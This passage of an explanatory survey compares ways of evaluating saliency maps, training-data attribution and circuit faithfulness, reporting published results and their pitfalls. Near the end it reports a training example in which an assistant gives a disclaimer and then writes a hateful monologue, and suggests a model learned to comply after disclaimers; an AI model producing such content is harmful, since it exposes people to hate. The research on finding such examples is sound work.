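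For each method, Tomsett and colleagues also correlated the AOPC scores from the two removal orders across images. The correlations ranged from 0.11 for the edge detector to 0.77 for SHAP. They should have been negative, since a good score is high for one order and low for the other. Instead, methods tended to do badly in one test on the images where they did well in the other, most likely because the network loses confidence more easily on some images, whichever pixels are removed. Frog pictures, for instance, gave better scores in one order and worse in the other.

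These results all come from one small network and one dataset, and Tomsett and colleagues say they do not apply to saliency metrics in general. The paper presents the results as proof that such metrics can be unreliable, and advises others to run the same checks on their own models.

### What to put in place of a removed pixel

Even for a linear model, the replacement value can determine which attribution method scores best. Suppose f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights of 1 and 3 and feature values of 10 and 1. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by its weight times its value, which is 10 for the first feature and 3 for the second. The best deletion order therefore starts with the first feature, which gradient times input ranks first. If the replacement values are instead only 0.5 below the original values, the drops are 0.5 and 1.5, and the best order starts with the second feature, which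 the plain gradient ranks first.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, work this out for linear models of any size. When features are replaced with zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and two methods that mask parts of the input get the best possible deletion score. When the replacement adds random noise between 0 and 1 to each feature, they conclude that the plain gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) are best. The proof for noise seems to have a sign error. The noise is positive on average, so adding it to a feature with a large positive weight raises the output, and the output falls fastest when noise is added first to the features with the most negative weights. The result does hold for noise that lowers the features on average. For both kinds of noise, the best order depends only on the weights, so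 replacing features with zero and adding noise to them still favour different methods.

Nobody can derive the winner like this on real networks, so Picard and colleagues compared methods by experiment. They ran more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. They tried 11 replacements for the removed pixels, including single colours, several kinds of noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion ranking changed heavily with the replacement, both on ResNet-50 and on a vision transformer, a newer type of network.

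Insertion gave a much steadier ranking on ResNet-50, though less so on the transformer. Picard and colleagues think this stability is misleading, because an insertion test starts from an image made entirely of the replacement value, which resembles nothing in the training data. They measured how unusual each altered image was by its distance from the nearest training example in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from highly unusual images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal ones. Insertion may therefore mostly measure which method brings the image close to the training data fastest.

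The ideal replacement for a removed feature would eliminate its information while keeping the image close to the network's usual inputs. None of the common replacements did both, and those that removed more information produced more unusual images. The network even classified some plain fills with high confidence, although they look empty to a person.

To fix this, they compute a separate replacement image for each network. An optimiser adjusts an image to bring the network's last layer before the output as close to zero as possible, so that the image contains almost no evidence for any class, though it may not find the best such image. These images balanced the two aims better than the usual replacements. Confirming that the resulting ranking of methods is right would still require a test against planted ground truth.

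Another option is to have an image generator fill the removed area with plausible content. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, mask the 10% to 50% of an image that an attribution method ranks highest and have Stable Diffusion repaint that area as the classifier's second most likely class. The method gets credit only if the prediction changes to that class. They found that with the usual replacements, many attribution methods were hard to tell apart from random maps. On the older, convolutional networks, repainting changed the top-ranked method from SmoothGrad to GradCAM or FullGrad.

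Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad had done well because its scattered pixels confuse the classifier. Their own metric, however, may favor coarse maps. The generator cannot repaint isolated pixels well, so they first reduce each map to patches 16 pixels wide, which probably suits GradCAM, whose maps are already coarse. They also report that their ranking agrees better with human preferences, which is evidence of plausibility more than of faithfulness.

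Picard and colleagues have a more basic objection to generated replacements. Suppose a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution highlights the snow, but when the snow is removed, the generator fills the gap with more snow. The prediction stays the same, so the correct method scores badly. Asking for a specific other class, as Cohen and colleagues do, should make this less likely, but the result still depends on which replacements the generator tends to produce.

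Combining the two orders of removal does not solve the problem either. Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, much like the combined score from 2015, and found the rankings more consistent. Picard and colleagues repeated this with 10 replacements and 12 methods, and the ranking still changed depending on the replacement. The replacement value causes a similar problem when researchers ablate components inside a model.

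### Comparing scores across models

Some researchers use AOPC to compare models instead of methods, for example to argue that a new way of training makes a model easier to explain. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows that this comparison can mislead even when the attributions are perfect. Two of its toy models add up four features, each with a value of 1. The first uses weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second uses 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The true attributions are the weights. When the most relevant features are removed first, the first model gets an AOPC of 0.75 and the second 0.90 (the paper divides by L instead of L + 1). The second model scores higher only because it relies mainly on one feature, so its output falls faster.

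The possible range of scores differs as well. No ordering of the features can give the first model an AOPC outside 0.50 to 0.75, while the second can score anywhere from 0.35 to 0.90. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible).

Perfect attributions now score 1 on both models. An AOPC of 0.70 becomes 0.80 on the first model and 0.64 on the second. Finding the exact limits requires trying every order of the features, which is feasible for texts of up to about a dozen words. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders at each step.

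They applied this to language models of the BERT and GPT-2 generation. On short Yelp reviews of restaurants and shops, the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 could be nearly perfect or mediocre depending on the model. They then used Kendall's tau to compare the rankings before and after normalising.

| Dataset | Ranking of models, most relevant first | Ranking of models, least relevant first | Ranking of methods, most relevant first | Ranking of methods, least relevant first |
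|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The conclusions at risk are therefore mostly comparisons between models. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies from leading venues that compared AOPC across models, several of which used it to support a new training strategy or architecture. Those comparisons may need to be redone. Conclusions about which method works best on one model mostly hold. For a single input, normalising cannot change the order of the methods, because it rescales all their scores by the same limits. Small changes in the order appear only after averaging over inputs, since normalising gives more weight to inputs with a narrow range between those limits.

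Normalising doesn't make the altered inputs more natural, because the lowest and highest possible scores are computed from the same masked texts as the score itself.

### Retraining on the altered data

A classifier trained only on whole photographs may fail on one with many pixels greyed out, whichever pixels they are. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still contained most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and most of the original drop in accuracy came from the altered images being unlike the training data.

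They therefore proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked pixels in each image, for example the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger fall means a better attribution method.

Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels removed. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient) did no better than a random choice of pixels. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than the single estimates it averages. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages squared gradients and one that takes the variance of the gradients, did far better than random.

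ROAR tests a different network from the one that produced the attributions. If we removed "tedious" from every review and retrained the film-review model from the earlier example, the new model would learn to use "wooden" and might lose no accuracy, although the old model had used both words. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, and they remove features in several stages, expecting accuracy to drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone.

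A second problem is that ROAR's scores depend on the shape of the removed region. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each bird photograph in a dataset, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. The retrained network reached 71% accuracy with the scattered pixels missing but only 28% with the rectangle missing. ROAR therefore rates the rectangle as a much better explanation, even though neither choice contains any information about a network.

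Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps before running the test. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet it improved the average score in 76 of 81 comparisons on ROAR and 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later variant meant to correct some of ROAR's biases. This evidence is a little weaker than the rectangle result, because blurring might also remove noise that hid a good signal. Across methods, blurriness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy. Song and colleagues recommend reporting each map's blurriness next to its score.

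Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, trace ROAR's poor verdicts on respected methods to negative scores. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so strongly negative pixels, many of which are part of the object, stay in the image. Suppose a wing shape raises a classifier's raw score for "kite" by 1 and for "eagle" by 2. The probability of "kite" may then fall, so the wing gets a negative attribution for "kite". After ROAR has removed the other evidence, the new network can learn to recognise kites by the wing, and its high accuracy makes a correct attribution look bad. The two methods that succeeded in the original study never give negative scores, which may be part of the reason they did well.

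One fix is to rank pixels by the absolute value of their scores. Cai and colleagues prefer keep-and-retrain (KEAR), which keeps the top-ranked pixels, removes the rest and retrains, so higher accuracy indicates better attributions. Adjusting only the last layer of the original network, on a tenth of the training data, can be about 100 times faster than full retraining. Because the other layers stay fixed, the test also remains closer to the network that the attributions describe.

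They first compared three methods on three small image datasets, removing 90% of the pixels. Under ROAR, all three did worse than random, and integrated gradients ranked first on one dataset and last on another. Under KEAR and its lower-compute versions, integrated gradients ranked first every time. On ImageNet, they used one of the lower-compute versions and scored each method by the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-ranked pixels and one for removing the pixels with the largest scores of either sign.

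| Method | ResNet-50 | SwinT (a transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothed integrated gradients | 30.07 | 30.05 |
| Integrated gradients | 21.50 | 3.31 |
| Expected gradients | 20.73 | 15.59 |
| Gradient times input | 13.04 | 2.14 |
| SmoothGrad | 9.58 | 14.43 |
| Plain gradient | 2.84 | −5.02 |

Integrated gradients falls from second place to fourth on the transformer, where it barely beats random. Cai and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with the function (x₁ − x₂)², explained at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The features cancel out along the straight line between these points, so integrated gradients assigns zero to both, although changing either one alone would change the output. Adding noise moves the calculation off that line, which may be why the smoothed version does well on both networks.

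KEAR has weaknesses too. Cai and colleagues count integrated gradients' win in KEAR's favour because theory led them to expect it, but a metric chosen because it confirms an expected winner is poor evidence for that winner. They also fill removed pixels with the same baseline value that integrated gradients uses, and the linear example shows how such a match can help a method. Keeping the top pixels also measures something different from removing them, just as the two orders of AOPC measure different things. An extended version, *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025), suggests comparing the two results. For a good method, accuracy should be higher after removing the lowest-ranked pixels than after removing the highest-ranked ones. A test with blurred maps would show whether KEAR shares ROAR's bias toward certain shapes.

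### Choosing settings to choose the winner

With so many defensible settings, a researcher can look for one that ranks a favourite method first. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this deliberately in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They compared three methods on four image datasets by the area under the deletion curve, varying the number of pixels removed at each step, the replacement (two kinds of noise, or blurring) and whether the attributions were rescaled first. These options, all common in published work, gave 18 combinations.

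On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, switching from uniform noise to blurring changed the top-ranked method from Saliency, a plain gradient method, to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). On a set of chest X-rays, Wickstrøm and colleagues could make any of the three methods rank first.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (typical settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
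| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Lower values are better within each row. The 0.4 gap between Saliency and KernelSHAP in the last two rows may be noise, since the test used only 500 images, but LRP's fall from first place to a distant last is much larger. On ImageNet, Saliency stayed first whichever method they tried to favour.

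As a defence, they propose ranking the methods under every combination and averaging the ranks. Saliency scored best on three of the four datasets, including ImageNet, under the typical settings, but it had the worst average rank on all four across all 18 combinations. An honest researcher who copied the typical settings from earlier papers would have reported a winner that most alternatives do not support. But the ranks varied a lot between combinations, so the averages do not establish a reliable order either.

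Average ranks also depend on which settings and rival methods the researcher includes, so someone could still tilt the result by choosing favourable ones. Researchers would find it harder to hide a chosen setting if they published every method's score under every combination they tried, said which combination they had picked before seeing any results, and released the attribution maps so that others could try settings they left out. A random ranking and an edge detector belong in the same table, since a high score for either would show that the settings are at fault.

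## Training data: relevance against influence

An experimenter can delete a word from a text or grey out some pixels and rerun the model in seconds. Testing a training example the same way requires retraining the model without it, so researchers often rank training examples with scores that need no retraining. These scores don't all measure the same thing.

Suppose a language model completes "Barack Obama was born in" with "Hawaii", and a developer wants to see the training examples behind that answer. The developer could look for relevant examples, which state the fact, or influential ones, which changed the model in a way that made the answer more likely. A sentence that states the fact may have had almost no influence if the model had already learned it from a thousand others. The model could also have inferred the answer from a sentence that doesn't state the fact, such as one that says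 Obama was born in Honolulu.

### Fact tracing and keyword search

Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, named this task fact tracing and built the first quantitative benchmark for it. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on Wikipedia sentences labeled with the facts they express. For each test question, the correct training examples were the sentences that express the same fact. To make it more likely that the model had learned something from these sentences, they kept only questions that it got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards.

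BM25, a standard keyword search formula, served as the baseline. It scores a sentence by the words it shares with the question and answer, gives rare words more weight, and never looks at the model. Its main rival, TracIn, estimates how much a training step on a sentence z would reduce the model's error on a question q:

influence of z on q = g(q) · g(z),

where g is the gradient of the error with respect to the model's parameters. The product is large when learning z and learning q would push the parameters in the same direction. TracIn adds up this product over several saved versions of the model, and Akyürek and colleagues first scaled all gradients to the same length. A third method compared the model's internal representations of the two texts.

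Scoring every sentence this way would have taken too long, so for each question the methods ranked a smaller set: all the correct sentences, BM25's top 100, 100 random sentences with the same answer and 100 other random sentences. BM25 gets the same score on this set as on the whole collection, but the other methods have fewer wrong sentences to rank than they would in the whole collection.

BM25 still had the best mean reciprocal rank, at 0.78. TracIn reached 0.62 at best, the representations 0.64, and a combination of the two 0.68. On recall at 10, the same combination scored 0.616 and BM25 scored 0.609. That gap is smaller than the variation between samples of questions, so it is weak evidence that the combination has better recall.

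The result reversed on invented facts about numbered entities. The same entity might appear as "entity-3300" in one sentence and "entity-MMMCCC" in another, which makes keyword matching harder. TracIn had a perfect reciprocal rank, compared with 0.88 for BM25, and 99.5% of its top ten were correct, compared with 52% for BM25. The invented facts also could not have been in mT5's original training data, while many of the real ones probably were, since that data included Wikipedia. The experiment changed both the naming of entities and mT5's prior exposure to the facts, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the reversal.

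### Scoring the same lists for influence

These labels mark the sentences that express a fact, and the benchmark relied on an untested assumption that the same sentences taught the model that fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) scored methods separately on finding text that expresses a fact and text that teaches it. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and tested it on 5,415 facts. They compared BM25 with Gecko, which matches texts by meaning, and with TrackStar, their own gradient method. TrackStar also scales gradients to the same length and gives less weight to directions that all the questions share.

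For relevance they used reciprocal rank and recall at 10, which in their version is the share of questions with at least one fact-stating example in the top ten. For influence they introduced the tail-patch score:

1. Take the finished model and give it one more training step on a single retrieved example.
2. Record the change in the probability of the correct answer.
3. Repeat from the same finished model for each of the top ten examples.
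4. Average over the examples and over all questions.

The first search covered 19.6 million labelled Wikipedia sentences, and the second covered everything in C4.

| Collection | Method | Reciprocal rank | Recall at 10 | Tail-patch (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41 |
| Wikipedia | Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31 |
| Wikipedia | TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90 |
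| Wikipedia | Sentences labelled as stating the fact | – | – | +0.52 |
| C4 | BM25 | 0.687 | 0.845 | +0.83 |
| C4 | Gecko | 0.636 | 0.826 | +0.54 |
| C4 | TrackStar | 0.338 | 0.515 | +2.11 |

BM25 finds a fact-stating passage in C4 much more reliably than TrackStar, but TrackStar's passages raise the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much. Better retrieval of relevant text would not close this gap in influence, because even a method that retrieved only sentences labelled as stating the fact would score 0.52 on tail-patch, against TrackStar's 0.90.

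C4 has no labels, so a language model judged whether each passage supported the fact. People who checked a sample disagreed with 13% of its positive judgments and 11% of its negative ones. That much disagreement is unlikely to explain a difference as large as the one between 0.69 and 0.34.

The size of the collection can matter as much as the metric. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each question came with 300 wrong candidates, but 0.001 among all 19.6 million sentences.

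### What tail-patch favours

A plain gradient step of size s on an example z shifts the parameters by −s × g(z). The error on a question q then changes by about −s × g(q) · g(z), which contains the same product that TracIn computes. Tail-patch therefore measures something close to what gradient methods are designed to estimate, which gives them an advantage over keyword search. But on C4, a gradient method that did not scale gradients to equal length scored only +0.04, compared with BM25's +0.83, partly because it retrieved long, irrelevant passages with large gradients.

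Tail-patch also measures what an example would add now, which can differ from what it contributed during training. If a model learned early that Munich is in Germany, further training on the passages it learned this from may add nothing. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason TrackStar retrieved fewer fact-stating passages for the most common facts than for moderately common ones.

Many of TrackStar's other passages look like evidence the model used to guess. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about an American professor called Alemayehu Mariam. The model may have learned to associate the first name with Ethiopia. Reciprocal rank gives no credit for this passage, even though it could correctly explain how the model reached its answer. Other passages are probably noise, such as an advertisement for a podcast about comics,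 which was the top passage for a question about where Cadillac was founded.

For moderately common facts, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% shared at least part of a name with it. The share of relevant passages also grew with model size and training length, so relevance and influence may align more closely in stronger models.

### Newer benchmarks

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the 2022 benchmark with 285 facts and ten supporting examples for each. On Pythia-1b, a small language model, even the two relevance metrics gave opposite rankings of representation similarity and EK-FAC, an influence method that also estimates how the parameters interact. EK-FAC scored higher on recall at 50 (0.132 against 0.120), and representation similarity scored higher on reciprocal rank (0.231 against 0.197). This reversal matters little for choosing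 a method, because the gaps are small and have no error bars, and BM25 was far ahead of both, with 0.780 on recall and 0.680 on reciprocal rank.

A retraining test on the same benchmark produced a more important reversal. For Llama 3.1 8B, BM25 placed 87% of the supporting examples in its top 50, while LESS, a gradient method, placed 4% there. Jiao and colleagues then removed each method's top ten examples and fine-tuned the model again. It answered 39% of the questions correctly without BM25's examples and 29% without those from LESS. Removing the LESS examples also caused the largest drop in accuracy on the two smaller models. This supports the tail-patch verdict without relying on a single gradient step at the end of training.

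To make keyword matching less useful, Jiao and colleagues also planted false facts. In half of the training examples about an entity such as Italy, they replaced its name with another, such as Canada, so that the model learned to make the same substitution on new questions. It might then output that Pietro Ferrero died in Canada because it was trained on a statement that a cheese came from there. The examples with the substitution count as correct, even though none of them mentions Ferrero.

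BM25 lost its lead on this benchmark, and for each of the three models, the two relevance metrics ranked different methods first. The last column shows which method left the fewest false answers after its top ten examples for each entity were removed and the model was retrained.

| Model | Best by recall at 50 | Best by reciprocal rank | Best by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1b | LESS | Gradient similarity | LESS |
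| Llama 3.2 1B | Gradient similarity | EK-FAC | Gradient similarity |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gradient similarity | LESS | Gradient similarity |

On all three models, the method with the highest recall also did best in the retraining test, and the method with the highest reciprocal rank never did. One likely reason is that reciprocal rank depends only on the first correct example, while the retraining test removes ten. Three models is a small sample, and on Pythia the top two methods were almost tied, with 12.4% and 12.7% false answers. Recall also doesn't reliably indicate the size of the effect. On the 8B model, gradient similarity and representation similarity had nearly identical recall, 0.626 and 0.625. Removing the examples chosen by gradient similarity left 1% false answers, while removing those chosen by representation similarity left 20%.

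*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) found the same split between relevance and influence on OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training data. A language model rated the relevance of the top training example for each of 1,000 queries from 1 (irrelevant) to 5 (nearly the same task). Influence was measured with a tail-patch score.

| Method | Relevance | Tail-patch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 2.83 | 0.144 |
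| LoGRA | 2.49 | 0.546 |
| LoRIF | 3.04 | 0.986 |

LoGRA and LoRIF are influence methods that store compressed gradients. LoRIF compresses them further, so it can start from more detailed gradients. Representation similarity finds more relevant examples than LoGRA, but training on them has about a quarter of the effect of training on LoGRA's. LoRIF ranks first on both relevance and effect, so a method doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other. These tail-patch scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Li and colleagues trained on the top eight examples together in a single step and chose the learning rate by hand.

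### The linear datamodeling score

Tail-patch only adds examples. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether a method can predict what happens when a model trains without some of its data. Li and colleagues computed it for GPT-2 small as follows:

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each containing half of the examples.
2. Train five new models on each subset, and average how well they predict a given query text.
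3. For each subset, add up the scores that the method gave to the examples in it. The sum is the method's prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between the predictions and the measured results across the 100 subsets, then average over all queries.

A score of 1 means the method always orders the subsets correctly. EK-FAC scored 0.39, LoRIF 0.34, LoGRA 0.31, TrackStar 0.26 and representation similarity 0.01.

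Like AUC-IoU and noise mass, but unlike the other metrics in this section, LDS depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. It also uses every example, while tail-patch uses only the top few. LDS and tail-patch still agreed closely across the gradient methods that Li and colleagues tried on GPT-2 small. They agreed least on representation similarity.

They also ran the most direct test, removing one example at a time. With only 1,024 training texts and 50 removals, this took 2,550 training runs, because they repeated everything with 50 random seeds to average out chance differences. LoRIF's scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects and LoGRA's had 0.36, so the two methods ranked in the same order as on LDS.

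### Correcting for training noise

Two models trained on the same subset give somewhat different results, because training involves random choices such as the order of the examples. This noise lowers a method's LDS even if its predictions are perfect. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, published a correction for this. It starts from a classical formula for the ordinary correlation:

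measured score = noise-free score / √(1 + λ/R),

where R is the number of models trained per subset, and λ is the variance caused by training noise divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. The Spearman version shrinks in much the same way.

The typical λ was 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task. With five models per subset, a method with a noise-free score of 0.50 would therefore score about 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.49 on the question-answering task. A reader might wrongly conclude that the method works less well on images.

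To correct the score, Vary and colleagues train at least two models on each subset. They estimate the noise from the spread between models trained on the same subset, then subtract it from the total variance. They can then reproduce the usual five-model score, at the same accuracy, with two to five times fewer training runs.

For a single query, the correction cannot change which method scores highest, because R and λ are the same for every method. It could change the order of two methods with close scores after averaging over queries, because it raises scores more on noisy queries. Vary and colleagues don't test whether this happens. The correction matters more for comparisons between tasks, or between papers that trained different numbers of models per subset.

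A second kind of noise can more easily change the winner. A method's scores vary with the particular trained model it analyses, so researchers often average them over several models. The same formula applies, with the number of models averaged in place of R and a noise ratio c in place of λ, but c differs between methods. Suppose method A would score 0.50 without this noise and has c = 3, while method B would score 0.40 and has c = 0.2. B wins by 0.37 to 0.25 with one model, but A wins by 0.44 to 0.40 with ten. Neither verdict is wrong, since some users have enough compute to analyse only one model. Vary and colleagues could usually predict a large ensemble's score from two members, which would show whether a noisy method is worth the extra computation.

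### Examples that act together

LDS adds up one fixed score per example, so it cannot represent examples whose effects depend on each other. Suppose a model answers a question correctly if it has seen passage a or passage b, and seeing both adds nothing. Each passage needs a score of 1 to predict the result when the model has seen only that passage, but the two scores must add up to 1 to predict the result when it has seen both, so no pair of fixed scores fits all these cases.

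Widely repeated facts are a more extreme case. If 20 passages state a fact and any one is enough to teach it, a random half of the training data will miss all 20 about once in a million draws. Almost every model trained on such a half will therefore learn the fact, so a method that found the 20 passages will score about the same on LDS as one that ignored them, even though a developer who wanted to remove the fact from the model would need to find all 20.

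Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, measured how much a sum of fixed scores can miss. They split the training data of a small reasoning model into 24 groups. The model had to chain several relations to answer a question, and more than one group covered each relation. They fitted a linear predictor, which adds up a fixed score for each group, to the results of 1,024 training subsets and tested it on new subsets. Its normalised error was 0.67, compared with 0.07 for a predictor that lets the effect of one group depend on which others are present. When they removed every group that covered one of the required relations, the linear predictor's error was about twice the other predictor's (2.74 against 1.40).

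They designed this task to have strong interactions. In a more ordinary test, which fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on examples about sport and music, the linear predictor explained 58% of the variation between subsets and a single interaction model explained 67%. How much LDS misses therefore depends heavily on the data. On data like the reasoning task, even the best possible list of fixed scores would get a poor LDS, so a low LDS on such data isn't necessarily evidence against a method.

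### Passages in a prompt

The evidence for an answer may also be in the prompt, for example when a search engine supplies a language model with documents. Experimenters can then measure influence directly by removing passages and rerunning the model, without retraining it. They still have to choose how many passages to remove at a time.

Suppose two passages in a prompt both state the answer, and a third makes it slightly more likely. Removing just one of the first two changes nothing, because the other still states the answer. Removing the third lowers the log-probability of the answer by 0.2, and removing the first two together lowers it by 3. A leave-one-out method, which scores each passage by the effect of removing it alone, ranks the third passage highest.

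If the metric is the drop after removing the top passage, leave-one-out wins by construction because it ranks passages by that drop. If the metric is the drop after removing the top two, a method that ranks the two answer passages first beats leave-one-out by 3 to 0.2. A reader who wants a source to cite needs one of those two passages, both of which leave-one-out scored at zero.

### Which target to use

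Some of the disagreement between relevance and influence is error. The podcast about comics is unlikely to have taught a model anything about Cadillac, and a perfect influence method would not rank it first. Relevance labels also miss some supporting passages, which lowers the score of a method that finds them. But in some tests the methods were good at different things. Error cannot explain why sentences labelled as stating a fact raised that fact's probability less than TrackStar's choices did, or why removing the examples LESS chose did more damage than removing those BM25 chose.

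Checking whether an answer is true, or crediting a source for it, requires text that states the answer. BM25 is a good way to find such text and takes very little compute. Relevant text can also reveal errors in a benchmark. Of the 1,592 answers from Chang and colleagues' model that were marked wrong, TrackStar found passages supporting 28.5%. Many of these were correct alternatives, such as placing Victoria Park in the United Kingdom when the benchmark expected Australia.

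A developer who wants to change the model's behaviour needs influential examples, and the best test is the one closest to the planned change. Tail-patch suits decisions about what to add to the training data. To decide what to delete, the developer should remove the top-ranked examples in each list and retrain at least a smaller model, because LDS and single removals can both miss examples that can substitute for each other.

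Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless ones and compared LESS with WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text. WildGuard was better at finding the unsafe examples, with an average precision-recall score of 0.83 against 0.63 to 0.70 for LESS. But when they removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained, removing those chosen by LESS led to fewer harmful answers than removing those chosen by WildGuard in all nine comparisons. The individual figures are noisy, and a few models became less safe after the removal. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain such a consistent result, although the comparisons share models and test sets. A company that has promised to keep harmful text out of its training data should still prefer WildGuard, whatever the effect on the model.

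Influence methods can also find problems that nobody thought to search for. In OLMo-3-7B's training data, LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked the same example first for many queries on sensitive subjects. In that example, the assistant adds a disclaimer and then writes a hateful monologue. Representation similarity did not retrieve it for those queries, which looked nothing like it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model had learned a general habit of complying after a disclaimer. They chose this case because the methods disagreed on it, and they did not retrain the model without the example, so the finding is a lead for a developer to test.

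## Circuits: how the replacement value decides which one looks best

An experimenter can cut a connection inside a trained model and rerun the model without retraining it. The receiving component still needs an input, so the experimenter must supply a replacement value. As with pixels, that value can determine which circuit looks best.

### How researchers score a circuit

To test a circuit, researchers leave its connections working, replace the signals on all the others, and compare the output with that of the intact model. They mostly use one of three replacements:

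- Zero replacement sets each outside signal to zero.
- Mean replacement uses the signal's average over many prompts.
- Resampling uses the signal that the same connection carries on a different prompt, the donor.

Suppose a model's output is the sum of two signals, a and b. Signal a is 3 on every prompt. Signal b is 2 on the test prompt, −2 on the donor prompt and 0 on average. The intact model outputs 5 on the test prompt, and the better circuit is the one whose output is closer to 5.

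| Replacement | Output of a circuit that keeps only a | Output of a circuit that keeps only b |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 2 |
| Mean | 3 | 5 |
| Resampling | 1 | 5 |

The circuit with a ranks first under zero replacement. The circuit with b ranks first under mean replacement and resampling because the average and the donor both supply the constant 3 that it lacks. Zero replacement removes everything a signal carries, while the other two remove only what varies between prompts.

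Researchers also have to choose how to compare the outputs. The logit difference is the model's raw score for the right answer minus its raw score for a wrong one, and researchers often report how much of the intact model's difference the circuit recovers. The KL divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next words:

KL = the sum over all words of p × ln(p/q),

where p is a word's probability in the intact model and q its probability in the circuit. It is 0 if the two always match. An invented example, with all other words treated as one, shows how far the two scores can diverge:

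| | "Mary" | "John" | Other words | Logit difference recovered | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% | 0 |
| Circuit P | 80% | 10% | 10% | 300% | 0.16 |
| Circuit R | 6% | 3% | 91% | 100% | 1.85 |

Circuit R hardly ever names either person, but its logit difference is perfect because "Mary" is still twice as likely as "John".

### Small changes of procedure

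The most studied circuit is the one that Wang and co-workers found in GPT-2 for the "Mary and John" task. With mean replacement, it recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, rescored it with other common procedures. They replaced single connections instead of whole components, used resampling instead of averages, or ignored which word positions the circuit specified. Some procedures gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The procedure that best matched Wang's hypothesis, which replaced single connections at specific positions, gave a median score well over 100%.

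The order of averaging and dividing also affected the score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, while computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives 138%. Miller and colleagues also found that averaging percentages gave a higher score on the real circuit, where a few individual prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

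A donor can also add information. In another task, a model names which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing every signal with an average gives an accuracy of about 33%, the same as guessing. Taking every signal from a donor prompt about an athlete in a different sport gives 0%, because those signals point to the donor's sport.

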